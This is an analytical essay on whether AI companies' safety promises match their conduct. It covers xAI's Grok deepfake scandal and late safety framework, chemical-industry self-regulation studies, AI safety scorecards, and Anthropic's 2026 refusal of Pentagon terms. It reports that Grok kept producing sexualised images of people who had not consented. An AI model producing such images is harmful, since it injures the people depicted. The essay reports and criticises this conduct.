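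Powers's point about sensors also applies to xAI, which couldn't reliably correct harms that hardly anyone was looking for. The EU's Digital Services Act requires X to assess the risks of its service, but Vergnolle found that none of its three annual reports had assessed Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". She also cites internal documents, reported by The Washington Post, according to which Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when the chatbot was gaining tens of millions of users. The size of the team was largely xAI's own choice rather than a shortage of capacity, like the small boiler, because the company announced on 6 January that it had raised $20 billion.

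Vergnolle goes further and says the safeguards were missing "in the name of speed, edginess, and market value". The evidence that xAI lacked safeguards is much stronger than the evidence of why it lacked them.

### A promise nobody defended

xAI was also one of the companies that promised at the 2024 Seoul summit to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. That month it published an eight-page draft, which applied only to unspecified future models, and said that a revised version would follow within three months. The Midas Project, the watchdog that Gallagher works with, put the deadline at 10 May. TechCrunch reported that the date passed without any acknowledgement on xAI's official channels. xAI published the framework on 20 August, 102 days late. It had released Grok 4 in the meantime, and published that model's card on the same day as the framework, six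 weeks after the launch.

The missed deadline is a fairly clear case of a company knowing about a failure and not fixing it. Outsiders had complained publicly, and the fix was to finish an existing draft. During the same months, xAI was rewriting Grok's instructions within hours of some complaints, so publishing on time was evidently not a priority.

It's harder to say why. Two or three safety staff may not have had time to finish the framework, or xAI may have been reluctant to bind itself to what the framework would require. Meeting those requirements could be a large burden, even though writing them down takes little work. Having a framework in late 2026 is weak evidence of xAI's priorities, since California law now requires one.

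### The position in late 2026

Grok continued to produce sexualised images after the January restrictions, despite ongoing pressure from regulators and courts. Reuters found in February that it would still sometimes make sexualised pictures of people even when told that the subjects had not consented. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found explicit material still on the platform. Occasional failures are compatible with real effort, because people keep looking for ways round safeguards, but material that stays up for months is harder to excuse.

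xAI continues to put responsibility on users. In July it sued a South Carolina man for allegedly making child sexual abuse material with Grok, its first such case, as Stanciuc reports in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (2026). This enforcement action by the developer shows that it will spend some money to deter abuse. It also supports xAI's position in the lawsuits that blame the company, so xAI had reason to bring it whether or not it cared about the victims.

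The plaintiffs in those lawsuits want changes to Grok itself. The British MP Jess Asato wants the High Court to order permanent safeguards, according to Stanciuc's *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (2026). Tech Times UK's *MP Who Campaigned Against AI Porn Says Grok Generated Sexualised Images* (2026) reported that by October Asato was also asking xAI to delete the images of her. AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026) reported that two Democratic attorneys general sued Musk's companies on 23 November, arguing that the companies avoided safeguards when they designed Grok. Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026) summarises a more specific allegation in its headline. If the states prove that allegation, they will have shown that xAI intended Grok to produce nudity, but they would still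 need other evidence that xAI intended or accepted the mode's use on real people without consent.

Ofcom said in October that X was handling reports of illegal hate and terrorist content faster but that serious concerns remained (The News International, *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content*, 2026). The European Commission had still not finished its investigation when Vergnolle wrote in December, the week an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect.

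### How much six episodes can prove

Powers's test identifies what a system defends, but not why. Musk may believe that the media have biased Grok and that he is making it more accurate. X may have kept the image tools for the money, out of a belief in free expression, or because its managers doubted the early reports. Each motive would lead to much the same delay. They would lead to different behavior if, for example, a safeguard drove users away from X but protected no opinion that Musk cares about.

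The data are also weak. Powers could repeat his experiment with new disturbances, but outsiders can only study the scandals that occur. They hear about the corrections that journalists notice, and rarely about a bad answer that xAI fixed quietly or a complaint from Musk that nobody acted on. Suppose, with invented numbers, that xAI would change an answer Musk disliked 90% of the time if it were defending his views, and 30% of the time if it were only making routine adjustments. One such change would have a likelihood ratio of 3, and two independent changes would have a combined ratio of 9. But Musk's two complaints came about three weeks apart, during a single effort to change Grok's politics, so they aren't independent and their combined ratio is less than 9.

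Outsiders could collect better data fairly easily, because anyone can question Grok and xAI publishes many of its instructions. They could ask Grok the same few hundred questions every day and log every public complaint about its answers, whether or not it led to a change. After a year, they could compare how often Musk's complaints and other people's were followed by changes, and whether those changes lasted.

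## Promises scored against conduct: the chemical industry and AI companies

When many companies make the same promise, researchers can compare them with companies that didn't make it, which is impossible with xAI alone. They need a measure of conduct that covers both groups. The American chemical industry has one because manufacturers have had to report their toxic emissions to the government since 1987.

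### Whether Responsible Care members polluted less

An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The industry's main trade association responded in 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care, which every member had to adopt. Its codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. Members chose their own targets, assessed their own progress and sent in a form signed by the chief executive. A decade later the association hadn't expelled any member for failing to comply. AI developers' safety frameworks work in much the same way.

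An influential test appeared in 2000, when King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with non-members across 3,606 facilities between 1987 and 1996. They added up each facility's releases of 246 chemicals, weighted by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. Large plants naturally release more, so they then worked out how much a facility of a given size and type would normally emit:

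relative emissions = actual weighted emissions − emissions expected for that size and type of facility

Companies with higher relative emissions were more likely to be members, as were large companies, well-known ones and those in the dirtier branches of the industry. In the main analysis, members improved more slowly than non-members after joining. A stricter analysis, which in effect compared companies before and after they joined or left, found no significant difference, but it had little data because few companies changed status. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about saying the programme had done harm, but more confident that it hadn't sped up members' improvement.

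The industry as a whole cut its weighted emissions by nearly half in those years. Non-members began improving faster after 1990, possibly because Responsible Care turned public attention towards them. Members kept improving at about their old pace, though they may have looked dirtier than they were because they reported their emissions more carefully.

*Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, a working paper by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, studied 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001 and found that members' plants showed no reduction in pollution relative to similar plants elsewhere, once it accounted for which companies chose to join the programme. In several versions of the analysis their pollution was 7–9% higher, which is more than the 6% that the average plant was cutting each year. In the raw figures, toxicity-weighted air pollution per worker fell by 11.8% a year at members' plants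 during the 1990s, against 2.6% at other plants. But the companies that join may differ from others in ways that affect pollution anyway. To account for this, they used the fact that a company joins on behalf of all its plants. Local pressure on a plant in New Jersey, for example, might lead a company to join, which also brings in its plant in Louisiana for reasons unrelated to conditions there.

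In The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry replied to its critics that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and a security programme that outsiders would verify. Outside certification became compulsory for members in 2005. *Third‐Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found that it had no discernible average effect on emissions at 821 plants. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no discernible effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities, although accidents are rare enough that a modest effect would be easy to miss. These results are surprising because King, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, lists impartial checks among the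 common features of effective programmes, along with some power to discipline members.

The likely reason is that an auditor can certify that a company has and follows a management system without certifying that it pollutes less. The trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, says in *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) that nearly 1,200 facilities undergo outside audits and that hazardous air pollutants have fallen by 6% since 2017. These figures cover only members, so they don't show whether members did better than other companies.

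### Why a company with a bad record might sign

In August 2019 the chief executives of 181 companies signed a statement from the Business Roundtable, a group that represents large American employers, committing them to deliver value to workers, customers, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. In *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?*, Raghunandan and Rajgopal (2023) compared the federal penalties 141 of the signatories received for breaking the law with those of other listed companies, weighted so that the two groups matched on size, profitability, growth and other financial features.

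Signatories were 21.2 percentage points more likely to have a violation in a given year. The gap was 14.3 points for labour law and 10.8 for environmental law, and none of these gaps narrowed after the companies signed. The results held when Raghunandan and Rajgopal matched companies on the number of employees, which matters because a larger workforce gives a company more chances to break a rule. Fines are a poor measure of how serious the violations were, because federal law keeps penalties low. The median fine for a workplace safety offence is under $10,000. The main comparison stops in 2020, a year after the signing and during the pandemic. Extending it to 2021 didn't change the results, but a company could take longer than that to reform.

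In earlier research, Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita reported that few of the chief executives had asked their boards before signing, which suggests that the executives didn't see the statement as a change of strategy. In a later paper, they looked for changes in the signatories' bylaws, governance guidelines and directors' pay. Fortune (2021) reported that the Business Roundtable strongly objected to that paper and its method.

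Companies with worse records have more to gain from a reassuring promise. A polluter that joins a respectable programme becomes harder to tell apart from cleaner companies, and it can point to its membership if something goes wrong. This selection effect can make a useful programme look useless. Suppose an industry has 100 clean firms emitting 10 units each and 100 dirty firms emitting 20. Dirty firms are three times as likely to join, and joining cuts a firm's emissions by a tenth.

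| | Members | Non-members |
|---|---|---|
| Clean firms | 20 firms, 9 units each | 80 firms, 10 units each |
| Dirty firms | 60 firms, 18 units each | 40 firms, 20 units each |
| Average per firm | 15.75 units | 13.3 units |

Members emit 18% more than non-members, even though joining the programme cuts a company's emissions by a tenth. A government deciding whether to ask for such promises should care about that cut. For someone judging a single company, membership raises the odds that the company is dirty from even to 3 to 1, a likelihood ratio of 3. A promise that appeals most to companies with something to hide is evidence against the companies that make it.

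This effect is probably weaker among AI developers, because nearly all the prominent ones have signed something. Seven of the nine companies that the Future of Life Institute grades had signed the commitments made at the 2024 Seoul summit, which include publishing a safety framework. By June 2026, five of the seven had published one, while the French company Mistral and the Chinese company Z.ai had not. Neither of the two non-signatories, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, had published one. Signatories were therefore more likely to have published a framework, but with only nine companies, and laws in California and Europe now also pushing companies to publish, nobody can say that the promise made the difference.

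Raghunandan and Rajgopal also found that two commercial ratings of companies' social and environmental conduct ranked the signatories above their peers. Such ratings tend to reflect how much a company discloses and have little connection with its violations or emissions. Scorecards for AI companies could easily have the same fault.

### Scoring the White House promises

In August 2025, Wang and colleagues produced the most systematic scorecard of AI companies' promises. They split the eight commitments that companies had made to the White House into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. For example, one promise about research on social risks became four indicators covering empowering trust and safety teams, advancing safety research, advancing privacy and protecting children. Two researchers separately scored all 16 companies on every indicator, and the whole team settled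 the roughly one quarter of the 480 judgements on which the two disagreed.

A company got a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. It got zero if the documents fell short or the search found nothing. Journalism and leaks didn't count either way. A zero can therefore mean that the company broke its promise, that it kept the promise without publishing evidence, or that the search missed the evidence.

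The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, while Anthropic scored 80%, Google 76.7% and Microsoft 73.3%. Apple scored lowest, at 13.3%, but it signed a year after the first companies and so had much less time to publish anything. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety work, averaged 74.4%, and the other ten companies averaged 40.7%.

Companies scored lowest on securing model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average as both 17% and 22.9%, but only the lower figure can be right. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero and none scored above two thirds, so the average couldn't have exceeded 5 × 66.7% ÷ 16, or 20.8%. The next weakest area was rewarding outsiders who report flaws, at 34.4%. A low score here is harder to excuse than silence about security, because a company that offers such rewards has good reason to advertise them.

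Some of the high scores mean little. Watermarking, or marking audio and images as AI-generated, scored 92.2% largely because companies that made no audio or images got the points automatically. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, but they also do this to market the models. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues chose to give credit for constructive steps even where a company's other conduct contradicted them.

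OpenAI ranked first on evidence covering 2024, the year it disbanded the Superalignment team, to which it had promised a fifth of its computing power. It still earned the point for advancing safety research because it published such research. The indicator wasn't designed to measure whether a team got the resources it was promised.

The study also has no comparison group like the chemical plants outside Responsible Care. It scores only companies that signed, at one point in time, so it can't show whether the promise changed how any of them behaved. Wang and colleagues recommend that future signatories publish a report, perhaps after six months, on what they did to meet each commitment. These reports would be most useful if the companies also said what they would have done anyway.

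### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's index is broader, and its reviewers could consider news reports and lawsuits as well as companies' own documents. The Summer 2026 edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts read the evidence, and each gave letter grades in the areas they knew. The institute converted the grades to points, from 0 for an F to 4 for an A, averaged them within each area, and then averaged the six areas.

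The table shows the overall result, the results for two of the six areas, and the White House scores. "Current harms" covers safety tests of released models, privacy, incidents and military use.

| Company | Overall score | Current harms | Information sharing | Score from Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | B− | B+ | 80% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C or C+) | C | B− | 83% |
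| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C | B− | 77% (Google) |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | D− | D+ | 67% |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D−) | C− | D | Not a signatory |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D−) | C− | D | Not a signatory |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | F | D | Not a signatory |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | D− | D− | Not a signatory |
| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | F | D− | Not a signatory |

The institute gives OpenAI a C in its table and a C+ in its text. The industry scored lowest on existential safety, meaning plans for controlling AI much more capable than today's. No company scored above a D+ in that area. Reviewers also marked down the four leading American companies for weakening their promises to pause.

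Meta ranks fourth overall, well ahead of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, but it does worse than both on current harms, the area that the institute describes as covering demonstrated outcomes rather than commitments or processes. Reviewers cited a $375 million jury finding over children's safety. Meta's overall score is higher because it has a published safety framework, a whistleblowing policy and more testing, all of which may well prevent harm later. Someone who cares mainly about how products affect people now would rank the companies differently.

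### The evidence on rhetoric and conduct

The institute sums up its criticism of the reassuring messages from leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI as "safety rhetoric outpaces revealed behavior". The statements and policy positions that the reviewers read, which are in the appendix, support a somewhat different conclusion for each company.

"Reassuring" fits OpenAI best. In 2023 Altman asked senators for federal licensing and outside audits. By 2025 he was telling Congress that requiring government approval would be "disastrous", and writing that living through the arrival of superintelligence would be "impressive but manageable". But OpenAI was already pressing EU officials to weaken parts of the AI Act in 2023, and in 2024 it opposed SB 1047, a California safety bill. The gap between Altman's statements and OpenAI's lobbying was wider when he was asking for licensing, and it narrowed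 because his tone moved towards the lobbying. It didn't close completely, since in November 2025 OpenAI still described the risks of superintelligence as potentially catastrophic.

The reviewers also faulted OpenAI for opposing SB 53, California's law on AI safety disclosures. The appendix lists "no public stance" on that bill, but it describes a letter in which OpenAI urged the governor to harmonise California's rules with federal and global ones instead of adding more. The reviewers may have read this as opposition. They also mentioned a link to Leading the Future, a political fund that campaigns against AI regulation it considers burdensome. Brockman co-founded the fund, but OpenAI says the company doesn't directly fund such groups. In OpenAI's favour, the appendix records that it endorsed a safety bill in Illinois, although the reviewers thought it had backtracked to do so.

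At Google, the contrast is largely between different people. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has warned that the risks of AI deserve to be taken as seriously as climate change. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told a 2025 summit that the biggest risk could be "missing out". Google opposed SB 1047 in its own name, but for the more recent state bills the appendix mostly cites trade groups that Google belongs to. A trade group's position is weaker evidence about any one member, though a member as large as Google could easily disagree in public.

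xAI's record on legislation is nearly blank. Musk supported SB 1047 and told a jury in 2026 that AI "could kill us all", while xAI took no public position on almost anything else in the appendix. So the gap is between a chief executive's alarm and his company's silence. For xAI, the failing grade on current harms, which rests partly on Grok's sexualised images, is much stronger evidence of its priorities than its missing opinions on bills.

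The headline finding leaves out Anthropic, although the appendix contains a similar criticism of it, that leadership conviction and corporate commitment "have begun to move in opposite directions", because Anthropic's warnings grew sharper while it weakened its own safety commitments. Anthropic supported more of the safety bills than its rivals did, which may be why the finding leaves it out. But the mismatch between its warnings and its commitments is the same kind of evidence and should count in the same way.

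### Testing the scorecards

Both scorecards partly measure how much a company publishes. In the index, disclosure affects more than the grade for information sharing. Leaving that grade out and averaging the other five published grades barely changes the order. Only Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which were 0.01 apart, swap places. Several companies got an F for risk assessment because they had disclosed almost nothing to assess. A company that tests its models thoroughly but says nothing would get much the same grade as one that doesn't test, though a company that had done thorough tests would probably publish them to get the credit.

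Each reviewer decided how much each indicator should count within an area. This lets an expert ignore a trivial indicator, but it also prevents outsiders from reconstructing a grade. The institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C reflects agreement or an A averaged with an F. A different panel might eliminate the difference between OpenAI's 2.28 and Google DeepMind's 2.01, but almost certainly not the difference between Anthropic's 2.66 and Mistral's 0.33.

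Mistral says the index penalises companies that release open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. It has a point about at least one indicator, which measures whether a company stops customers from training the safeguards out of its models. A company can't do that once anyone can download the model. But another indicator gives companies credit for supporting outside safety research, including through access to models, and that ought to help open-weight developers. Releasing open weights also doesn't explain why Mistral came last, since Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai do the same and both scored more than twice as much. Mistral had published no safety framework, despite promising one at Seoul, and didn't answer the institute's survey. It also did badly on safety tests that can be run on any model, and its chief executive has called warnings about extreme risks "distraction tactics".

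The institute campaigns on AI risk, and some of its views are built into the scoring. One indicator rewards companies for answering the institute's survey. Another rewards them for endorsing an October 2025 statement that calls for a ban, for now, on developing superintelligence, and the appendix at one point describes that statement as the institute's own. The top grade for information sharing requires a company to push publicly for stronger safety standards, so a company that thinks a bill is badly written loses marks for saying so. At least one reviewer, Sneha Revanur, leads a group that campaigns for AI regulation. None of this makes the underlying evidence wrong, and the institute publishes most of it, so readers who don't share its views can use the evidence and disregard the grades.

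### What an average says about priorities

Both scorecards put Anthropic, OpenAI and Google ahead of Meta, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because both rely heavily on those companies' own documents.

A larger problem is that an average counts all kept promises equally, even though a company's priorities show in what it gives up to keep a promise. Imagine two companies that each keep 15 of 30 promises. One keeps the 15 that required no sacrifice. The other keeps five of those and ten that delayed its products or lost it customers. Both score 50% despite this difference. An indicator that every company satisfies, such as describing what its models can do, has a likelihood ratio of about 1, so dropping it would lose no information about priorities.

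Single indicators can be more informative, especially where one company's conduct removes another's excuse. Companies reasonably say that publishing details of their security could help thieves, but for each of the three indicators on protecting model weights, Wang and colleagues found at least one company that had published enough to earn the point. The eleven companies that scored zero could presumably have published as much. Some of them have a better excuse, because they mostly don't develop their own models.

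Changes over time are also useful, because they compare a company with itself. The institute kept 35 indicators from its previous edition, so a fall is less likely to come from a change in what the index measures. xAI dropped from fourth to seventh. For the first time since the index began, it also didn't return the survey, though it presumably could have.

The AI industry lacks a counterpart to toxic emissions, a measure of harm that companies must report whether or not they have promised anything. King and Lenox thought their study would have been almost impossible in many other industries because they lacked such data. California now requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and New York will require it within 72 hours. These laws define incidents narrowly, as events such as a theft of model weights or a loss of control that injures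 somebody, so the number of reports should stay small. Researchers could still use them to examine whether the AI companies that promised the most did any less damage, as King and Lenox did with chemical plants.

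## Actions that cost something: Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

Promises that are hard to keep reveal more about a company's priorities than easy ones, though scorecards count both equally. In February 2026 Anthropic kept two limits on the military use of its models after the US government threatened to blacklist it, and the government then carried out the threat. How much this reveals about Anthropic's priorities depends on what the company expected to lose and gain by refusing, and on how its rivals dealt with the same customer.

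### Why cost carries information

Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender loses nothing by sending it and nobody can enforce it. It works well between people who want the same thing, such as two drivers agreeing which side to pass on, but badly when the sender gains from being believed whether or not the message is true, as an AI developer does when it tells regulators that it puts safety first.

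In 1973 the economist Michael Spence worked out when an action can convey what talk can't. In his example, employers can see how much education applicants have but not how productive they are. A productive worker is worth 2 to an employer and an unproductive one is worth 1. Each unit of education costs an unproductive worker 1 but a productive worker only ½, because studying comes more easily. If employers pay 2 to anyone with at least *y* units and 1 to everyone else, getting the education raises a worker's pay by 1. So

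- unproductive workers don't bother if *y* > 1
- productive workers do bother if *y* ÷ 2 < 1, which means *y* < 2

Any education requirement between 1 and 2 units separates the two groups, even though education in this model teaches nothing. They separate because studying costs one group more than the other. If it cost everyone the same, no requirement would separate them, however high.

Giving up a contract costs any developer the same money, but a developer that cares about the limit it is defending also avoids a use of its product that it thinks is wrong. A refusal is convincing when the loss is larger than anything an indifferent developer could hope to gain by looking principled.

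In a 1997 paper about international crises, the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two kinds of costly signal. Leaders can tie their hands by making a public threat that will embarrass them if they back down, or they can sink costs by doing something that is expensive whatever happens next, such as mobilising troops. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, but this also makes war more likely. An AI developer ties its hands when it publishes a safety commitment, and sinks costs when it pays for safety research.

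### The report that angered Altman

*Decoding Intentions*, published in October 2023 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applied these ideas to AI and added two categories of cost to Fearon's. A company incurs installment costs in the future, for example by accepting continued checks on its systems. It incurs reducible costs at the start but may recover them later, as when it invests in models that are easier to interpret.

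One of the report's case studies compared OpenAI with Anthropic. OpenAI had published a detailed system card with GPT-4, but the researchers thought its earlier launch of ChatGPT had drowned out the signal this sent by setting off a rush among competitors. Anthropic had held back its own chatbot, Claude, until another company released a similarly capable one. The researchers took this as a sign that Anthropic was willing to forgo revenue to avoid such a rush.

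In hindsight, Anthropic seems to have lost a lot by delaying its chatbot, because ChatGPT won an enormous number of users. But when Anthropic first decided to wait, nobody knew how popular a chatbot would be, so it may have expected to lose much less. That makes the delay weaker evidence of restraint.

Helen Toner, who co-wrote the paper, was on OpenAI's board at the time. In *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, Hetzner (2024) reports Toner's claim that after the paper came out, Altman lied to other directors to try to push her off the board, which was already discussing whether to fire him. OpenAI did not respond to Hetzner. Axios (2023) also named the paper as one source of tension, and the New York Times reported that Altman had told colleagues the paper was dangerous for OpenAI while a federal agency was investigating the company. A chief executive would understandably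 object to a director publicly praising a rival's approach to safety. Altman's objection also suggests that a reputation for safety was valuable to OpenAI, and the more valuable such a reputation is, the more an insincere developer will give up to acquire one.

### What the Pentagon demanded

Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California set out the main facts of the 2026 dispute, which are uncontested, in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's policy for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance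 of Americans.

That autumn the department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that all the department's AI contracts include a similar clause. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an adversary could sabotage military systems. He warned that he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits.

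Two days later, Amodei publicly refused in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), giving a different kind of reason for each limit. He objected to mass domestic surveillance on principle, and argued that the law hadn't caught up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. He opposed fully autonomous weapons because he considered current models too unreliable. He wrote that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence, and that the department had turned down his offer of joint research to make them more reliable. Anthropic could therefore relax the weapons limit later without contradicting itself.

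On 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments such as Hegseth's six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, and he issued the formal designation on 3 March. The next day Emil Michael, the official who had written the memo justifying the designation, sent Amodei a new contract draft and wrote that they were "very close". The department nevertheless cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

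### What the courts decided

The government had used two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | District court, San Francisco | Suspended Trump's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and the first designation |
| 8 April | Appeals court, Washington | Refused to suspend the second designation |
| 27 August | District court, San Francisco | Ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism |
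| 25 September | Appeals court, Washington | Upheld the second designation by 2 to 1 |

Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) also reported the August decision, and ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) said that decision was still in effect after the September one. Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) explains that the September ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree.

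The Pentagon argues that it can't depend on a supplier that might restrict lawful operations. Judge Gregory Katsas accepted this for the majority, citing the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, had criticised Lin's decision on similar grounds. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought a contractor that openly enforces its restrictions is not the kind of risk the law covers. Lin also found that Anthropic has no technical way to alter or shut down a model once the military has deployed it.

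None of the judges had to decide whether Anthropic was sincere, but they disagreed about why the government had penalised it, which affects the answer. In its April order, reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), the appeals court said that Anthropic's refusal to authorise the two uses prompted the designation. Lin concluded that the government was punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had not shown that it would have done the same after a quiet refusal. If she is right, Anthropic might have lost only its military contracts by keeping the limits, and the rest of the penalty was for arguing about them publicly.

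### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

OpenAI received a Pentagon agreement with the same $200 million ceiling in June 2025, and Google and xAI received theirs in July. At the February meeting, Hegseth told Anthropic that his department had many other vendors who had never raised the same concerns.

OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon's classified networks within hours of Anthropic's blacklisting. Altman said the contract reflected two principles: a prohibition on domestic mass surveillance and human responsibility for the use of force. But OpenAI accepted use for all lawful purposes, and relied on existing law and its own technical safeguards to maintain those limits. It strengthened the wording on surveillance a few days later, after criticism. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei had called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". In *Where things stand with the Department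 of War*, Amodei (2026) apologised for the memo's tone and said it didn't reflect his considered views.

xAI reportedly accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified work that same month, without announcing any exceptions of its own. Google had removed a pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance from its published principles in February 2025. Its Gemini models were the first on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon platform that prompted the dispute with Anthropic.

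Anthropic and OpenAI named nearly the same two limits, so the difference between them is narrower than their public quarrel made it seem. It matters most when the law permits something a company opposes, such as the analysis of purchased records in Amodei's example. Anthropic wanted an exception for such cases, while OpenAI initially relied on the law to exclude them.

OpenAI's situation was similar to Anthropic's but not identical. OpenAI was negotiating as the Pentagon prepared to lose a supplier, which may have helped OpenAI get better terms. It had also seen what the government was threatening to do to a company that refused. Its acceptance therefore doesn't prove that it would have given in if placed in Anthropic's position.

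### How far the refusal should move an outsider

Anthropic stood to lose much more from the designation than the $200 million agreement was worth. It told the US District Court for the Northern District of California that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than 100 business customers had contacted it with worries, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

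Anthropic had a reason to emphasise its losses in court and to reassure customers on 5 March, when Amodei wrote that the designation did not affect the vast majority of them. Both statements can be true, because the formal letter was much narrower than Hegseth's announcement. The March injunction also limited the damage, and by April, according to news reports, the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use Anthropic's new model, Mythos. But when Amodei refused, he knew about the threats, which were serious, and couldn't have counted on any of that.

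Suppose an outsider is choosing between two hypotheses. Either Anthropic would give up serious money before dropping a limit it had set, or it is mainly commercial and would not. Suppose also that a principled company would refuse 60% of the time in this situation, and that a commercial company would refuse 10% of the time if it saw only losses. The likelihood ratio is then 0.6 ÷ 0.1 = 6. (These numbers, like those in the table, are invented.)

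A commercial company might also refuse because it expects to come out ahead, through a better reputation, easier recruitment or more sales. If it expected this, it might refuse as often as a principled company would. Its overall chance of refusing is then

(chance it expects a net gain × 60%) + (chance it doesn't × 10%)

| Chance that a commercial company expects a net gain | Its chance of refusing | Likelihood ratio | Even odds become |
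|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 6 | 6 to 1 (86%) |
| 30% | 25% | 2.4 | 2.4 to 1 (71%) |
| 80% | 50% | 1.2 | 1.2 to 1 (55%) |

The refusal brought Anthropic some benefits. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store that weekend. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, employees of OpenAI and Google, whom Anthropic would presumably like to hire, filed a court brief supporting it. Pentagon officials accused the company of seeking publicity. Michael wrote in his memo that it had become clear in the final weeks of negotiations that Anthropic was using the talks for its own public relations, and Hegseth called its position "corporate virtue-signaling".

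The timing is evidence against publicity as the main motive. Both limits were in Anthropic's terms for military users long before the dispute. Amodei defended them in private emails that began in December, before the press coverage, and repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. A company seeking attention could also have chosen a less risky opponent than a government that was one of its customers.

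By late February, though, Amodei had already discussed surveillance and autonomous weapons publicly, in a long essay in January and a newspaper interview on 12 February, so giving in would have been humiliating. Even a company with purely commercial motives might have refused at that point, especially if it had gone public expecting the Pentagon to compromise. The earlier decision to go public may therefore be more informative than the final refusal, but nobody outside Anthropic knows what it expected to happen.

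The middle row seems the most reasonable to me. The refusal is substantial evidence in Anthropic's favour, and much stronger than any pledge, but an outsider who began as a sceptic could reasonably remain one. The most useful additional evidence would be Anthropic's internal forecasts from before 26 February. If they predicted billions in losses and little benefit, the ratio would be closer to 6.

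### A narrow rule and the war in Iran

Keeping two limits doesn't show that Anthropic gives safety a high priority in general. It gave up most of its other restrictions in the same negotiation, which suggests that it valued them less than its relationship with the Pentagon, though some of those restrictions may have made little sense for military users. In the same month, Anthropic also weakened its commitment to pause development, which the next section covers.

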